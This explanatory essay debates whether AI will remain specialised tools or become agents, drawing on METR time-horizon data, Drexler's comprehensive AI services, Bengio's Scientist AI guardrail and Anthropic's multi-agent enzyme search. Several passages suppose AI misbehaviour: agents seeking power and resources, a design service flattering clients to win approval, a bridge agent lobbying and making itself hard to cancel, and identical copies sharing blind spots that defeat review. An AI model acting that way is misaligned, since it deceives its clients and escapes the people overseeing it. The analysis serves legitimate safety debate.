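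By contrast, a system that spends days running its own experiments has to plan, and if it rents computers and fetches data, its plans may have to account for the people who control those resources. More computing power would help with almost any experiment. So the mechanisms inside a computation are good evidence that choice improves intelligence, but only those that act on the outside world bring the kind of agency that could lead to power-seeking. Reinforcement learning on long tasks trains models for that kind of agency.

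### How much people delegate

Developers have put a lot of money and effort into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign against superintelligence, says this is because users want agents and investors are excited about them. The campaigners and the companies agree on this point. Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

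The research organisation METR measures how much AI agents can do alone by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving AI models the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length, in human time, of the tasks it completes with 50% success. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year.

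The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models also did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

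AI agents seem to handle much shorter tasks in everyday work than tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated length is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, which suggests that the tasks they can complete half the time are closer to three hours long than 27. The agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved inference, the running of trained models. Even so, some researchers ran up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day with these agents, which suggests that customers don't wait for agents to become reliable before using them.

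Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. By Google DeepMind's figures, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). By late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent progress, in an interview covered by The News International. The 88% is good evidence against full automation, but it doesn't show that the systems are tools, because a person can steer an agent without approving each step. For example, an engineer may tell an agent what to build, let it work for half an hour, and then correct its course.

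Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that among the company's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also found that in the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, so growing trust probably explains some of it. Experienced users also let the agent proceed without approval more often. Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

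Coding is an easy case for delegation, though. Programmers, unlike surgeons or judges, can test the result and restore an earlier version if the agent breaks something, which keeps *H* small. At the companies that use agents most, people also still make some of the larger decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

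### Pressure is not necessity

All this suggests that Pinker's second premise is wrong as a forecast about software, at least on the strict definition of a tool. But even strong pressure to build agents can be resisted. Gwern thinks the pressure will always be there, but he says that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may slow or stop adoption. For example, airliners have had capable autopilots for decades, but regulators still require pilots on board.

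One of Karnofsky's readers made a similar point about weapons: as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread lasting radiation. Another replied that some weapons could benefit nobody, whereas AI could offer something to almost everyone. Not building something is much easier when it has no customers. A rule against unsupervised agents would have to restrain companies that profit from them and governments that fear a rival will use them first.

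Such a rule would be easier to keep if tools could do most of what people want from agents. To that end, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world without acting in it or trying to please anyone. One part would generate theories that could account for the data. A second part would answer questions by weighing those theories, and would give probabilities where the theories gave different answers. The system could help scientists choose between experiments, which might keep much of the benefit of well-chosen data while leaving the final choice to people.

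Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail on agents. Before an agent acts, it would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. This could replace the reviewer who takes 30 seconds and misses most of the dangerous commands. But the plan assumes that agents will be in use, and it works only if the estimates are good for actions unlike any in the data.

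In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. None of the leading models of late 2026 works this way. Even a successful Scientist AI would face the problem Karnofsky's readers raised, because anyone with access could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and have another program carry out the answers.

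## Can many specialised services do the work of one general agent?

Companies can divide automated decisions among many machines. A bank might use one program to approve refunds, another to detect fraud and a third to answer the phones, and none would need knowledge of the others' work. Pinker expects AI to develop this way because he thinks a dedicated device does each job more efficiently. If he is right, a program could act without anyone's approval and still lack the broader knowledge needed to plan a takeover.

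### The chip in the washing machine

In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Deutsch gave his washing machine as a counterexample. Half a century ago, a washing machine ran on a custom circuit board that could do nothing else. Then microprocessors became so cheap that manufacturers preferred to program a universal computer to run the wash. The appliance stayed specialised, but the computer inside it could in principle run any program.

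Pinker replied that it would be unwise to play video games on a washing machine's chip, because its makers have built so much of its behaviour into the firmware or hardware. He said a modern game needs a graphics processor. Deutsch agreed that hardware for dealing with people would stay specialised, and thought that only the underlying computation might become general. Graphics processors are now an awkward example for Pinker, because companies train general-purpose language models on chips descended from them.

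A universal chip is cheap because manufacturers design it once and sell millions of copies. But as Deutsch himself pointed out, it comes with no knowledge of washing or anything else, and somebody has to supply that knowledge. The history of chips therefore doesn't settle whether one program can do many jobs well. That depends largely on whether knowledge gained for one job helps with the next.

Deutsch thought nobody can tell in advance which knowledge a problem will require. Someone in 1900 who wondered how to generate unlimited electricity would not have expected the answer to lie in the uranium atom, and a machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker granted that such a machine might need unrestricted knowledge, and asked only why it would need unrestricted goals. This is a good question about safety, but the concession weakens his case for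 specialisation, because a machine that may need to know anything is specialised only in the task somebody gives it.

### One model, many skills

Pinker had gone further in an essay that Aaronson (2022) published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, calling the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He defined intelligence as roughly the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A clever strategy for winning a basketball game is a stupid one for losing it on purpose, so he concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He thought nobody should care whether the best driving system would also be a good babysitter.

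Aaronson admitted he had no definition of general intelligence but offered an example. An AI that simulated Einstein's brain at a thousand times its normal speed, given the physics known in 1904, would discover special relativity in a few hours. Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", and cited his views on quantum physics and world government. He also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each added element doubles the number of theories, a searcher who works a thousand times faster can handle theories with only about ten more elements, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's gift for shortcuts as well as the extra speed.

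Aaronson's answer works for the search through theories, but it doesn't remove Pinker's other limit, that particle accelerators and clinical trials produce data only as fast as physical processes allow. Neither argument establishes whether generality is an efficient way to build useful machines.

Language models have been a better test. Pinker wrote in the 2022 essay that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could spoof them. People now use its successors for all three. In a Harvard Gazette interview a few months after the essay (2023), he was still comparing AGI to Superman's powers.

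In his October 2026 reply, Alexander adds evidence from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarise as a general factor, *g*. Researchers have reported similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Pinker had already answered the human case in 2022, comparing *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful measure of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves. The distinction is sound, but it matters little to a customer who finds that one system can both translate a contract and fix a spreadsheet.

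Alexander's comparison of GPT models is weaker evidence than it looks, because each generation had more data and computing power than the last. That could raise many scores at once even if the skills had nothing in common, just as phone cameras and batteries improved over the same years. He offers stronger evidence when he observes that models often gained skills nobody had specifically tried to train. When that happens, developers get the extra skill almost free, and the economics resemble those of the universal chip.

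Specialised systems are still in use. In 2022, Pinker wished for devices including an autonomous vehicle, a protein-folding predictor and a language translator. Robotaxis run on systems that their makers train for driving, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures and does little else. But general models now translate very well.

Pinker's forecast that AI would stay specialised also relied on his belief in 2018 that nobody was trying to build AGI. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, had counted 45 such projects in 30 countries in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), published three months before *Enlightenment Now*. His count was generous, since it included Europe's Human Brain Project, which was mainly neuroscience, as one of the three largest projects. The other two were DeepMind and OpenAI.

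### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) proposed a version of specialisation that fits this evidence better. *Reframing Superintelligence*, his report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which general ability belongs to a growing collection of services. If the collection can develop a new service for whatever task comes up, it is as general as an AGI would be, even if no single service is.

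A service delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources, in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, receives a document, returns it in another language and is finished. The bounds apply to the job, not to what the system knows. A good translator may need to know about law, cookery and teenage slang, and Drexler expected translation systems to use very broad knowledge. His services can therefore be far more knowledgeable than Pinker's gadgets, and a general language model can provide such a service.

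Drexler argues that a machine that optimises harder for a bounded task can take fewer resources, not more as many people fear. Suppose developers score a system by the value of its result, then subtract points for the resources it used and any side effects. A system that optimises this score strongly will use resources sparingly. The coffee robot would stop guarding the coffee machine as soon as guarding it lost more points than the slightly better chance of coffee gained. Somebody still has to decide how many points to subtract for the side effects that matter.

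Drexler thinks AI can improve AI without any system rewriting itself. One service might generate training data, another design a network, another train it, and several more test it. The product may be a better translator, or a better network designer that speeds up the next round. Developers can also separate learning from use. A driverless car, for instance, can run a fixed program while a central system learns from the whole fleet's records and prepares an update.

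People don't have to take part in every step of this process. Drexler distinguishes participation from guidance and monitoring, and argues that people can set aims and watch for trouble from outside the fast inner loop. This partly answers Gwern's point that human approval is slow. This answer works best for basic research, and Drexler says applications that act on the world raise different concerns.

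In the traditional story, the world gets superintelligence from an AGI agent that makes itself superintelligent. If research services can produce superintelligence without such an agent, agents become "a class of service-providing products" that developers can choose whether to build. Drexler expects that by the time anyone could easily build a strongly self-modifying agent, the world would already have most of what that agent could offer.

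### Building a bridge with services

Drexler's test case for planning is engineering design, which looks like work for an agent because it takes many steps towards a distant goal. Suppose a city wants a bridge. A forecasting service estimates the traffic at three possible crossings, and the council chooses one. A design service then proposes a dozen bridges with their costs and risks, and a separate service, which scores well only by finding faults, reviews them. The council picks a design, partly for its looks. Another service simulates floods, high winds and columns of heavy lorries, and a licensed engineer signs the drawings. Other services schedule the work and collect bids for steel, a manager signs the contracts, and an inspection service compares the bridge with the drawings as it is built.

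Each of these services can finish its task even if the bridge is never built. If the council cancels the project after the flood simulation, the simulation is still complete. A single agent with the goal of getting the bridge built would have the usual instrumental reasons to lobby the council, hoard steel and make the project hard to cancel.

The design service could still slant its advice. Suppose an honest proposal would be worth $10 million to the city and has a 50% chance of approval, while a flattering one would be worth $7 million and has a 90% chance. If developers score the service on each proposal's value multiplied by its chance of approval, the flattering proposal scores $6.3 million and the honest one $5 million. Drexler suggests scoring proposals on their expected results *if the client adopts them*, which gives the honest one $10 million and the flattering one $7 million. This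 removes the reward for persuasion, but it doesn't solve Armstrong's problem, since the best plan might still be one that gives the planner more control. Drexler also concedes that customers may prefer systems that tell them what they like to hear.

This arrangement suits a bridge project well. The decisions are few, slow and expensive, so the burden of human review is small compared with the harm of a mistake. Drexler counts the review as part of the value, because the council wants a bridge it likes. A team defending a computer network against an attack has far less time to deliberate.

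### Where Drexler parts from Pinker

Drexler shares Pinker's preference for systems with particular tasks, but he expects those systems to become superintelligent, perhaps quickly. Pinker told Deutsch that runaway AI seemed remote because knowledge has to come from experiments, which take time. Experiments limit the speed of AI research, where they often consist of training and testing a program, less than they limit medicine, where a trial may last years. Drexler's argument for rapid improvement begins with AI research.

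Pinker and Drexler also look for danger in different places. In his reply to Aaronson, Pinker wrote that there are as many hazards as there are AI systems, and compared them to falls, fires and drownings, each of which needs its own mix of policies and patches. Drexler worries about what the whole collection of services makes possible. He warns that the services could empower bad actors, produce addictive products and help people build dangerous agents. He also thinks the collection could grow towards power and resources even if no single service sought them, much as a plant grows towards light without wanting to. For example, a company whose services attract more users earns more money, buys more chips and sells more services.

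CAIS therefore gives Pinker a better argument for building specialised systems, but it doesn't support his dismissal of takeover scenarios. In Drexler's model, a dangerous agent may be fairly easy to build once excellent services are widespread.

### Would the services stay separate?

The bridge project also needs a coordinator when late steel forces changes to the schedule, budget and crane bookings. A service that does this job for two years, with authority over the other services, is hard to distinguish from an agent.

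The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo assessed Drexler's report in 2019 and between them raised two relevant objections. The first is that an integrated agent may perform better, because it can use what it learns in one part of a job in all the others, whereas separate services exchange only what their designers thought to pass on. The second is that people can assemble services into an agent. They could give a planning service a goal, send its plans to a service that carries them out, return the results to the planner and repeat. The loop as a whole would pursue the goal even though each service had a bounded task.

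Scott Alexander, who later quarrelled with Pinker, reviewed the report sympathetically the same year on his earlier blog, *Slate Star Codex*. He thought Drexler had shown how different Bostrom's agents would have to be from the AI of the time. A paper-clip system built with existing methods would study past attempts to make paper clips, then give people a plan for making them somewhat more efficiently. But because such a system would be less effective than an agent, Alexander expected pressure to build the agent eventually, and he wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

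Drexler's report argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions to machines, because speed matters less in those decisions and leaders can take a machine's advice while still making the choice themselves. This is plausible for a board deciding whether to build a factory, but less reassuring about the thousands of small decisions made beforehand, which may leave the board with only one realistic option.

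By 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler had partly revised his view. He had expected specialised services to run on specialised systems, but a single model could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He thought his account still held, because developers could use prompts and extra training to give a general model a narrow job. But he accepted that general agents were easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He also pointed out that a model that could imitate all sorts of human characters could readily act out a dangerous one. He said he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a well-organised group of limited ones.

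In 2023, Drexler observed that models had learned a great deal about the world with little or no learning through action, which made him worry less about extensive reinforcement learning. That reassurance is weaker now, because developers have since added a lot of this training, on tasks that require long series of actions. Drexler still holds his general view, however. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argued that people expect intelligent machines to preserve themselves because every intelligence they have known came from biological evolution. Pinker has made nearly the same argument since 2018.

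### 950 agents and one model

A recent search for new enzymes shows how developers now combine general models with a division of labour. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a research group that the company formed in the spring to test whether general AI models could speed up discoveries in biology. Many discoveries in biology began when a scientist noticed something odd. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene-editing medicines, as an unusual pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

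Researchers prompted around 950 agents to search a massive DNA database (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*). The agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*), or roughly 210 each if they shared the work equally. One agent spotted a series of repeats "by eye" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*), which led to an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers then confirmed the find in laboratory tests, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

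Much of this resembles Drexler's model. People chose the question and ran the laboratory tests, and the search had a definite product and end point. Anthropic's team also trains Claude in biology, which is the kind of specialisation Drexler described in 2023. But a general model still needs specialised equipment. Anthropic acknowledges that agents often lack reliable access to the databases they need, and that using coordinates from the wrong version of a genome can ruin an analysis. Deutsch's remark about washing machines, that input and output don't become universal, applies here too.

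The agents themselves fit Pinker's theory less well. Anthropic used many copies of Claude rather than the purpose-built DNA searcher that his theory, and Drexler's original picture of specialised systems, would lead one to expect. Claude Science, Anthropic's commercial product for laboratories, is similar. A lead agent divides a project among specialised sub-agents, and a reviewer checks the citations and calculations, but Quartz (2026) reports that they all run on existing Claude models, not a specialised one. The sub-agents differ mainly in their instructions and the software they can use.

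This matters for safety because Drexler's defence against collusion relies on variety. He wants systems with different abilities and knowledge to compete, and other systems to criticise their proposals. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of errors get past all three. If the reviewers are copies with the same blind spot, close to 10% might get through. If training gave a model an unintended goal, as it did in the coin game, all 950 copies would have it.

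The agents also had more freedom than the services in the bridge example. Anthropic says its scientists gave the searchers "only high-level direction", which makes them agents in the full sense. But The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a Copenhagen scientist doubts the AI made the discovery independently. He says his team had shown Claude their research, and that the AI's finding matched it. If he is right, the discovery owed more to human researchers than Anthropic's announcement suggests.

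Anthropic recommends that people make the decisions where mistakes would be most serious. At an event in January, its life sciences lead, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, advised against letting Claude "run open-loop", write clinical trials and deal directly with the US drug regulator, according to R&D World. In Drexler's original picture, the narrowness of each service would have provided some of this protection, since a system built only to search DNA couldn't run a clinical trial. Claude could attempt both, so the protection depends on which permissions people give it and whether they follow Anthropic's advice.
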